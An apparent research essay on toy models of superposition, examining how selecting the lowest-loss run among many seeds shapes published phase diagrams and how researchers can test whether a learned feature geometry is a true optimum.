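Only the best of 1,000 runs puts the boundary in the right place. Using too few runs always shifts the boundary in the same direction, shrinking the region of whichever solution is harder to find. Near the true boundary the two solutions have almost the same loss, so choosing the wrong one barely raises the loss but changes which solution the diagram shows.

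The example also shows that the ten-run rule gives nearly the same boundary as a single run. Elhage and colleagues' phase diagrams are therefore closer to showing what training typically finds, while their 1,000-run figures are much closer to showing the optimum. They also plot a theoretical phase diagram, which compares the losses of a few hand-picked solutions. Its agreement with the trained diagram is the best reason to think that failed runs did not distort the trained diagram much. For the pentagon and the square, they avoid the problem by also plotting the losses of failed runs, which shows where the two loss curves cross regardless of how often runs succeed.

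The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of model. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the phase diagrams, found that they look quite different with other activation functions, and suggested that some functions induce more polysemanticity than others. If changing the activation function also makes the superposed solution easier or harder to reach, diagrams from trained models will mix that effect with any change in the optimum. Redwood's later paper analyzes activation functions in a slightly different toy model, and that analysis is a better basis for a claim about the optimum.

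### For and against showing the best run

The case for selecting the run with the lowest loss is that Elhage and colleagues use toy models to find out which arrangement has the lowest loss at each sparsity. Stuck runs don't help answer that question, and loss is the right criterion for removing them. The optimum also depends only on the data, the architecture and the loss function, so another laboratory with a different optimiser should find the same one. But the share of failed runs can change with the learning rate, the starting weights and the length of training.

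Choosing the run with the lowest loss doesn't favour attractive pictures either. With eight identical features, in the limit where only one is active at a time, it would choose a heptagon with a feature missing over the regular octagon. Elhage and colleagues disclose what they did in both the 1,000-run experiment and the two-dimensional one.

They add that the typical solutions in the 1,000-run experiment "are often similar" to the ones they drew. This is helpful, but they don't report a measure of similarity or how many solutions were similar. In the same sentence, they write that choosing the lowest-loss runs "reveals even more structure" in how features align with neurons. If so, a typical run has less structure than the figures show. They also found that the best solution keeps the same weight configuration over a range of sparsities, but typical runs could vary more.

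For a reader who uses toy models to guess what a large network looks like inside, the typical run is more relevant than the best one, because nobody trains a large language model 1,000 times and keeps the best. Such a reader would learn little from a geometry that one run in 300 reaches, even if it were the proven optimum.

Readers can easily miss this distinction. *Emergent phases of superposition* makes both claims about small models. In its introduction, the feature vectors "settle into specific configurations", which is a claim about training, while its review of related work calls the polytopes optimal. Both passages cite Elhage and colleagues, whose selected two-dimensional pictures support only the claim about the optimum. Shi and colleagues advise interpreting an observed shape together with the training objective and the distribution of the features. It should also be interpreted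 together with the selection rule.

Selecting the run with the lowest loss also tends to understate that loss. If researchers rank the runs by a loss measured on a limited sample, the winner depends partly on sampling error. Among 1,000 equally good runs with normally distributed measurement errors, the lowest measured loss is on average 3.2 standard deviations too low. When two arrangements tie, as the triangle and the T do in the one-active-feature limit, sampling error alone could decide which one appears in the figure. Measuring all the final models again on one large, fresh sample removes most of this error. Henighan and colleagues' full-batch training losses have no such sampling error, although they still measure performance only on the training set.

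These objections are reasons to report a typical run, such as the one with the median loss, next to the best one. They don't rule out selecting the best run when the goal is to find the optimum.

### What the replications test

Independent replications could show whether producing the published pictures requires careful selection. Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment on their paper, and several had already replicated parts of it. They wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, which makes an undetected bug in the original code a less likely explanation for the results. However, they had discussed the preliminary findings with Elhage and colleagues beforehand.

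Sachan and McGrath both reproduced the basic demonstrations of superposition and the phase diagrams, and Sachan also reproduced the main plot for identical features. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing reproduced plots of the basic results, the clustered dimensionalities and the jumps during training "with very little fuss". This is encouraging because several of these figures have no stated rule, and reproducing them would probably have taken more trouble if they had depended on finding a rare run.

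The support is weaker for experiments where selection mattered more. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, repeated all the experiments with a ReLU on the hidden layer, including the one with 1,000 runs, and calls his findings identical. His comment does not give the number of runs he used. If he also kept the best of many, his work confirms the optimum but does not show what typical runs look like. None of the comments specifically mentions the two-dimensional experiment in which one of five features becomes rarer, although Elhage and colleagues needed repeated fits to get clean results there. Later work on two-dimensional models found that the result often depends on the seed.

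Adam Jermyn's repetition of the experiment on finite datasets is the most informative, because he lists what did not match. He found the same three regimes as Henighan and colleagues: memorised examples with small datasets, general features with large ones and something messier between them. Besides the later switch to general features, he found these differences:

- The messy regime began at about 100 training examples instead of about 700.
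- Test losses in that regime reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original.
- The biases grew about three times as large at their peak.

Every input has length 1, so a model that always outputs zero has a test loss of 1. The original models' test loss was slightly higher, while the errors of Jermyn's worst models were about 70 times as long as the input.

Seed selection is unlikely to explain the gap. Jermyn trained his models several times and found the same differences each time, so picking the best of a few runs would not have closed it. The original test losses are also averages over four models, and a single loss of 5,000 would have raised the average above 1,200. Henighan and colleagues are not very concerned about the mismatch, because they care whether the transition exists, not exactly where it falls.

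Hobbhahn's replication supports them on that point. He cut both the number of features and the sparsity by a factor of ten and still found double descent, in which test loss rises before it falls as the dataset grows, with very similar arrangements of features. The general picture therefore holds across changes of code and settings, but the dataset sizes at which the regimes change do not stay the same, so researchers should not treat those sizes as properties of the toy model.

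### What to report

For any figure based on several seeds, researchers should state the number of runs, the rule for choosing among them, all the final losses and the share of runs that ended in each geometry. They should also say whether the seeds changed the starting weights, the data or both. Finally, they should explain how they assigned runs to geometries, since a short sixth column might count as a feature under one threshold but not another.

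Shares estimated from few runs are imprecise. If none of ten runs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is still 26%, compared with 0.3% if none of 1,000 fails.

Two papers on other small networks offer examples of how to report convergence. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) tabulates how often very small networks converge from random starts, separately for gradient descent and Adam. Adam tended to get stuck more often on those problems, the opposite of what Jain found in toy models of superposition, so a convergence rate is hard to interpret unless the optimiser is named. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) plots the final losses of 100 runs in sorted order. It also reports a "hit time", the average number of random starts needed to reach a good minimum, which is 1/p for a success rate p. A solution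 that 1% of runs reach therefore has a hit time of 100.

Researchers can also keep failed runs in their averages. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) averages five seeds for each small classifier. In one case, seed 104 ended at 63% accuracy, about the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. The paper includes this run in the average, identifies it and explains that it caused the wide error band.

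A more general method comes from Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*. They propose reporting the expected result of the best of n runs as a curve, for every n up to the number of runs actually trained. Random seeds can be part of what varies between runs. Their formula is for accuracy, where higher is better. For losses it becomes

E[best loss of n] = Σ_l l × (P(L ≥ l)^n − P(L > l)^n)

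where the sum runs over the final losses that occurred, and each P is the share of runs with a loss at least as high as l, or higher than l. The calculation needs no extra training.

If 70 of 100 five-feature runs end in a pentagon with a loss of 0.0158 and 30 end in a square with a loss of 0.0667, the expected loss is 0.031 for one run, 0.020 for the best of two and 0.016 for the best of five. The curve of expected best loss against number of runs shows both the lowest loss and how many runs it takes to reach it. Two geometries can have the same loss, so the share of runs that end in each geometry is still necessary.

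Dodge and colleagues show that the number of runs can reverse a conclusion. They compared two text classifiers, trying 50 random settings for each. The simpler one, logistic regression, had the higher expected accuracy when fewer than ten trials were run, but a convolutional neural network did better with more trials. They also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported everything that Dodge and colleagues recommend.

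Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula is biased, and derived an unbiased alternative. Dodge and colleagues later compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) and found that the two biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which model was better than the unbiased one did.

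A biased estimator can be more useful than an unbiased one. Suppose the true success rate is 10%, so the best of ten runs finds the optimum 65% of the time, and a researcher estimates that 65% from only ten runs. The original method gives 49% on average, which is too low. Drawing the ten runs without replacement removes the bias and gives 65% on average, but any single estimate is either 0% or 100%. Training many more runs than the n of interest makes both problems small, and toy models take little compute to train.

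Interpretability research on larger models has similar problems with seeds. Much of it uses sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split another model's internal activity into separate features. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half of these features stay the same when only the randomness in training, including the seed, changes. The review recommends reporting this stability alongside the reconstruction loss. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the stable features carry most of the useful signal and the unstable ones have little effect individually. Low overlap between two runs' features can therefore exaggerate how much the runs differ in practice.

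Autoencoders, like toy models, can reach nearly the same loss from different seeds while learning different features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trains a very small autoencoder, with 15 features, from five seeds. The final losses all lie between 0.693 and 0.695, but pairs of runs share 93% of their features on average, and one pair shares only 80%. Publishing both ranges lets readers see how much the solutions differ despite their similar losses.

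It also matters which step the seeds affect. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests a method for finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. The method found nearly the same circuits in 40 runs with different seeds, with an average overlap of 0.973. The seeds changed the method's random choices, not the training of the network. The result is good evidence that the search is reliable, but a second network trained from another seed might contain a different circuit. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how structures form during training, notes that researchers usually do not know whether a circuit found in one language model would also appear if the model were trained from another seed.

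Examining every run takes a lot of resources for a language model, but few for a toy model. The model with ten features and five hidden neurons has 50 weights and 10 biases, so the parameters from all 1,000 runs behind one of its pictures would fit in a file of about 240 kilobytes. With that file, anyone could count the geometries, draw a typical run or apply a different selection rule.

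## How to test whether a geometry is a true optimum

Suppose a model with six equal, very sparse features and two dimensions levels off at a loss of 0.0687. The plot shows five long arrows and one short one. The exact results for this model are enough to diagnose the run, but most toy models have no such catalogue, so researchers need tests that work without one. Here are seven, from weakest to strongest:

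| Test | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the loss exactly or on a very large sample | a misleading loss from a batch or small dataset | the run may be unfinished |
| Lower the learning rate until the gradient is negligible | a run that is still moving, or jitter from batches | it may have stopped at a saddle |
| Compute the Hessian and discount symmetries | an ordinary saddle | a worse local minimum, or a kink in the loss |
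| Perturb and retrain | a shallow local minimum | a deeper one |
| Build rivals by hand | any known arrangement being better | an arrangement nobody has thought of |
| Search widely | better solutions that the search would often find | solutions it rarely or never finds |
| Prove a lower bound equal to the loss | every better solution | nothing |

This order suits showing that a solution is optimal. Constructing another solution with a lower loss is enough to show that it isn't, and may take less time than any of the earlier tests.

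### Loss and gradient

The loss on a batch can be far from the population loss. At the pentagon, the error is small when one of the five stored features is active and large when the sixth is, so its standard deviation across inputs is about 0.17. An average over 1,000 inputs has a standard error of about 0.005, which is too large to tell 0.0687 from 0.0618, the loss at 5+ (the pentagon whose missing feature has its best positive bias). With a million inputs, the standard error is about 0.0002.

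Random sampling is also wasteful when features are sparse, because most inputs have no active features. It is more efficient to sample inputs with one, two or three active features separately, then weight each average by how often such inputs occur. Testing two solutions on the same inputs also helps, because much of the sampling noise cancels in the difference between their losses.

The next test is to lower the learning rate, switch to exact gradients or very large batches, and keep training until the gradient is negligible. If the gradient has size g near an ordinary minimum, the loss can fall by at most about g²/(2μ), where μ is the smallest positive curvature.

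This estimate fails near a saddle. One example is an antipodal pair with an empty perpendicular direction, where one unused feature has a small positive bias. When that feature's column has grown to a length of 0.001, the gradient is only about 0.0002. A researcher who stops training once the gradient falls below 0.001 would call the run finished just before the model represents another feature.

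The example run passes both tests. Its loss stays at 0.0687 on a large sample, and its gradient shrinks to zero.

### Counting flat directions

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves around a point. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction. A negative eigenvalue means the point is a saddle, and moving in the corresponding direction lowers the loss. A zero eigenvalue means the loss is flat in that direction, at least to second order.

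Some zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are unavoidable, because rotating all the columns together never changes the loss. If the columns span all m dimensions, rotation accounts for m(m−1)/2 flat directions: one in two dimensions, three in three dimensions and 435 in 30. Reflecting the columns or swapping identical features also preserves the loss, but these changes are discrete, so they add no flat directions.

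For six features in two dimensions, the Hessian has 18 eigenvalues, one for each parameter.

| Solution | Loss | Flat directions | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (5) | 0.0687 | 4: rotation, the leftover column (2) and its bias | 7 |
| Pentagon with best positive bias (5+) | 0.0618 | 1: rotation | 8.5 |
| Hexagon (6) | 0.0482 | 1: rotation | 8.5 |

Counting flat directions can help detect unused features without a catalogue. The example run has four, and rotation explains only one. The other three suggest that the model is not using one feature, because each feature in a two-dimensional model has a column with two coordinates, plus a bias. In a model with m dimensions, each unused feature whose output stays at zero can add up to m+1 flat directions.

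The count also agrees with the learning coefficients of 7 and 8.5, which are half the number of directions that are not flat. When Chen and colleagues estimated the coefficients by random sampling, they got 7.7 for the pentagon, 9.9 for 5+ and 9.0 for the hexagon. When the full Hessian can be computed, counting its zero eigenvalues is more accurate than sampling.

A model with 400 features and 30 dimensions has 12,400 parameters, few enough to compute all the eigenvalues of the Hessian. A model with 10,000 features and 200 dimensions has about two million, and researchers can compute only a few of the lowest eigenvalues. They have to remove the rotations first, because otherwise the 19,900 zero eigenvalues from rotations would hide any small positive ones.

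The Hessian test cannot show that a minimum is the best one, since 5+ passes it with a higher loss than the hexagon's.

### Where the Hessian misleads

The Hessian can also be wrong about the curvature at a square, where many inputs put the ReLU exactly at its kink.

If four features are stored as a square and one antipodal pair turns by a small angle φ (in radians) while the other stays still, two of the four right angles shrink. The columns on either side of those angles begin to interfere, and the loss rises by about φ²/3, whichever way the pair turns. But common software for computing derivatives treats the slope of the ReLU at zero as zero, so at an exact square it computes zero curvature in this direction, as if the angle between the pairs could change without affecting the loss.

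After training, the dot products are tiny positive or negative numbers. Their signs determine which interference terms enter the Hessian, so two runs that reach nearly the same square can have different eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues handle this by treating each side of the kink separately. For the four-feature square, they list four learning coefficients, from 4 to 5.5, depending on the side. If rotation is the only flat direction, the coefficient should be the highest of these, 5.5, and a direct check of the loss on all sides of the square supports this.

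Near a kink, it is safer to measure the loss itself after small steps forwards and backwards along many random directions. These steps can miss a narrow set of directions in which the loss falls, so it also helps to retrain from the perturbed points.

### Perturbing and retraining

To test a wider neighbourhood, researchers can make copies of the trained model, add different random noise to all the parameters of each, retrain them, and count how many return to the same solution. Repeating this with larger noise shows roughly how far the basin of attraction extends.

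Small noise would probably have no effect on the example run. If the missing feature's bias is −0.5, noise of size 0.01 will not bring it near zero, so the feature will still receive no gradient. Changing that feature directly works better. Setting its short column to zero leaves the loss unchanged, and so does raising its bias to zero. The loss starts to fall once the bias is positive, and reaches 0.0618 when the bias is 1/12. Only a flat stretch of the loss separates the two pentagons, and resetting one unused feature lowers the loss by 10%.

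Getting from 5+ to the hexagon is harder, because the other columns have to make room for the sixth. On one path built by hand, the loss rises by about 0.009, or 14% of its starting value, before it falls. On a similar path from 4+ (a square with one missing feature at its best positive bias) to the pentagon, the loss rises by only about 0.001, or 1%. Both figures are rough, and a better path might have a lower peak, but they fit the training runs that Chen and colleagues recorded. Several of those runs went from 4+ to the pentagon, and none reached the hexagon.

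The same rough calculation suggests that 4+ is a very shallow local minimum, not a saddle. Growing the missing column to a small length r raises H, the total error in units of one missed feature, by about 0.6r², even when the corners adjust their lengths, angles and biases to help. But once the column is about 0.4 long, the loss can be lower than at the start. 4+ would therefore appear stable under noise of size 0.01, while noise of size 0.4 might turn it into a pentagon. Perturbation test results mean little unless they are reported with the size of the noise.

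### Building rivals by hand

A researcher can build the hexagon directly from its known column length and bias, then compare its loss with that of the example run. The run's loss is about 43% higher, which proves that the run did not reach the optimum.

For models without published values, a symmetric geometry to compare against is usually easy to find. All the features in a regular polygon share one length and one bias, so researchers need to optimise only two numbers. An alternative with two kinds of feature, such as three long columns alternating with three short ones, has two lengths, two biases and perhaps an angle. In higher dimensions, researchers can put small shapes in perpendicular subspaces and add up their losses.

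Researchers should then train from each rival geometry at the density of the original experiment, because the rival's best lengths and biases may differ there from those in the one-active-feature limit. Training also shows whether the rival is stable, and it may lead to an even better geometry.

If none of the alternative arrangements tried has a lower loss, that is only limited evidence that the solution is optimal, because people tend to try symmetric arrangements and the best one may be irregular.

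### Searching widely

A wide search can find arrangements that nobody expected. The simplest way to do one is to train from many random starts and compare the final losses. If 1,000 runs find nothing better, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any better solution that at least 0.3% of runs would reach, but a rarer one could still exist.

This limit applies only to the training procedure used. A solution could be unreachable from small random weights but easy to reach from long columns with zero biases. A search should therefore vary the starting weights, the biases and the optimiser as well as the seed.

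The number of geometries that only one run reached also helps show how complete the search is. The Good–Turing estimate from statistics uses the share of runs that ended in such geometries as the chance that the next run will find a new one. If 40 of 1,000 runs ended in geometries that no other run reached, about 4% of further runs should find new ones, so the search is far from complete.

Global optimisers are designed to escape local minima. Basin hopping, for example, alternates random jumps with ordinary minimisation. Bayesian sampling can serve the same purpose, but it also gets stuck. With 4,000 examples, Chen and colleagues found that most of their sampling chains started near 5+ and rarely left, and only one of those reached the hexagon. The hexagon's frequency in that test depended mainly on how many chains had started there.

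### What point-packing proofs can settle

Proving that a geometry is globally optimal requires a lower bound on the loss and a solution with that geometry that reaches the bound. For four features in two dimensions, zero is a lower bound, and the square reaches it. No equally simple bound is known for five or more features.

Removing one feature at a time gives a weak lower bound on the loss for six features. Each removal leaves a five-feature model, and in the one-active-feature limit the average loss of these six smaller models is no higher than that of the full model. The best six-feature loss is therefore at least as high as the best five-feature loss. If the pentagon is optimal for five features, the lower bound is 0.0158, about a third of the hexagon's loss, which leaves a large gap where a better solution could lie.

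Mathematicians have proved much more about a related problem, arranging points on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible. The best-known version is the Thomson problem, which places electric charges on an ordinary sphere. Elhage and colleagues show that the toy model's one-active-feature loss becomes a generalised Thomson problem under four conditions:

- All features are equally important.
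- A fixed number of columns have length 1.
- The other columns have length 0.
- All biases are zero.

Even the original Thomson problem is hard. Mathematicians have proved which arrangement is optimal for two to six charges and for twelve, but for most other numbers they have only the best arrangement found so far. Richard Schwartz (2013), in *The Five-Electron Case of Thomson's Problem*, needed a computer-assisted proof to show that the triangular bipyramid is optimal for five charges. After removing rotations, that problem has seven free coordinates, while the six-feature toy model has 17.

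Some other energies are easier to handle, such as the frame potential, which is the sum of (W_i·W_j)² over all pairs of unit columns, including each column with itself. For n columns in m dimensions, with n at least m, its minimum is n²/m, and Benedetto and Fickus proved in *Finite Normalized Tight Frames* (2003) that every local minimum is global. Gradient descent on this energy therefore can't get stuck in a worse local minimum.

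For five columns in two dimensions, the minimum frame potential is 12.5. Both the pentagon and a triangle combined with two columns at right angles reach this minimum, so the frame potential cannot distinguish between them.

Cohn and Kumar (2007), in *Universally Optimal Distribution of Points on Spheres*, proved that certain arrangements are optimal for a whole class of energies. These include regular polygons on a circle, and the tetrahedron, octahedron and icosahedron on a sphere. Ballinger, Blekherman and colleagues (2009) later ran very large computer searches for more such arrangements, in *Experimental Study of Energy-Minimizing Point Configurations on Spheres*. They found two new candidates, supported by experimental evidence but not proof. The hexagon in the toy model is also best treated as a candidate rather than a proven optimum.

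### Why the proofs do not carry over

Cohn and Kumar's theorem does not prove that pentagons and hexagons are optimal in toy models, because the toy model's interference does not meet its conditions. The theorem requires an energy that is smooth and has no negative derivative of any order with respect to the dot product. No such function can be zero over a whole interval and positive afterwards, but with zero biases the interference is zero for every negative dot product and grows as the square of a positive one.

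The frame potential fails for a related reason. It penalises negative dot products as much as positive ones, so an antipodal pair gets the same penalty as two identical columns. When only one feature is active at a time, the ReLU removes the interference between an antipodal pair but not between identical columns.

The sphere proofs also assume that every point stays on the sphere. In the toy model, the columns can have any length, so training determines how many features the model represents as well as where it places them. Each feature's bias also changes how much overlap that feature can tolerate.

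These freedoms change the loss a great deal. In the one-active-feature limit:

| What can vary | Pentagon, five features | Hexagon, six features |
|---|---|---|
| Unit columns, zero biases | 0.0637 | 0.1667 |
| Best column length, zero biases | 0.0535 | 0.1111 |
| Best column length and bias | 0.0158 | 0.0482 |
| Square with the other features dropped | 0.0667 | 0.1111 |

With unit columns and zero biases, the hexagon is much worse than a square that drops two features. With the best column length and the biases still at zero, the two tie exactly, so the hexagon's whole advantage comes from its biases. A theorem about points on a circle with no biases therefore could not show that the hexagon is the best solution of the toy model, even if the theorem's energy function had the right shape.

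A proof for the toy model would have to treat directions, lengths and biases together. One could divide the parameter space into small boxes and compute a guaranteed lower bound on the loss in each. With 17 free parameters, the number of boxes could be enormous, although the symmetry between identical features would reduce it.

### When the objective is different

A geometry that fails all these tests for one objective may be optimal for another, because the best geometry depends on the loss function, the activation function and the relationships between features.

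In a LessWrong post, Linda and Phil argue that squared error is unusually bad for training any toy model of superposition. They trained small networks with a linear readout and no ReLU to compress three, four or five on-or-off features into two dimensions. With one active feature per input, runs trained on squared error showed no consistent arrangement, and some columns nearly coincided. Cross-entropy, a loss for picking the right answer among several, gave clear superposition. The fourth power of the error also did so for some settings, but it made columns avoid pointing in opposite directions as much as in the same direction.

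Linda and Phil calculated that, under squared error, arranging three features as a triangle in two dimensions has the same loss, 1/3, as giving two features their own dimensions and dropping the third. Similarly, a tetrahedron in three dimensions has the same loss as dropping one of four features, 1/4. They suspected that every embedding that uses all the dimensions has the same loss when one feature is active at a time, but described their proof as incomplete.

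With T features and D dimensions, this model's loss is the squared distance between the T×T identity matrix and the network's overall matrix, divided by T. For any embedding that uses all D dimensions, the best linear readout makes the overall matrix a projection onto a D-dimensional space. The squared distance from the identity to such a projection is always T−D, so the loss is (T−D)/T whatever the angles between features. All such arrangements are therefore equally good, and an irregular one does not mean the run failed.

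The post's warning is too broad, however, because the standard toy model also uses squared error, yet its ReLU allows it to produce superposition. With four features in two dimensions, the square has zero loss in the one-active-feature limit, while keeping two features and dropping the others has a loss of 0.167. Shi and colleagues compare ReLU and linear readouts for two sparse features in one dimension. The ReLU readout recovers both features almost perfectly as they become sparser, but the best linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

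Quadratic activations, which Redwood Research used in its later toy model, also change the optimum. If the readout squares its input, a column and its negative give the same output. An antipodal pair is then as bad as two merged features, although it is one of the best arrangements under a ReLU. The absence of antipodal pairs in the quadratic model is therefore not a sign that training failed.

Correlations between features can make a bad arrangement good without any change to the network. Suppose two features share one direction, each with a squared column length of 1/2, so that both outputs equal the average of the two inputs. If only one feature is active at a time, this has the same loss as storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other. If both are always active together, with independent values, the expected squared error is 1/12 when they share a direction and 1/3 when one is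 dropped. Elhage and colleagues saw this merging in correlated pairs, where the model represents the sum of the two features and ignores their difference.

An antipodal pair makes errors only when both of its features are active. If the features are anticorrelated so that only one can be active at a time, the pair has no error at any density. Independent features would not be stored in antipodal pairs at high density.

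Weight decay also changes the objective. Training settles where weight decay's pull towards zero balances the gradient of the reconstruction loss, so that gradient does not reach zero and the columns end up slightly shorter than the exact values for the reconstruction loss alone. Before comparing such a run with the catalogue, a researcher should turn weight decay off and train a little longer.
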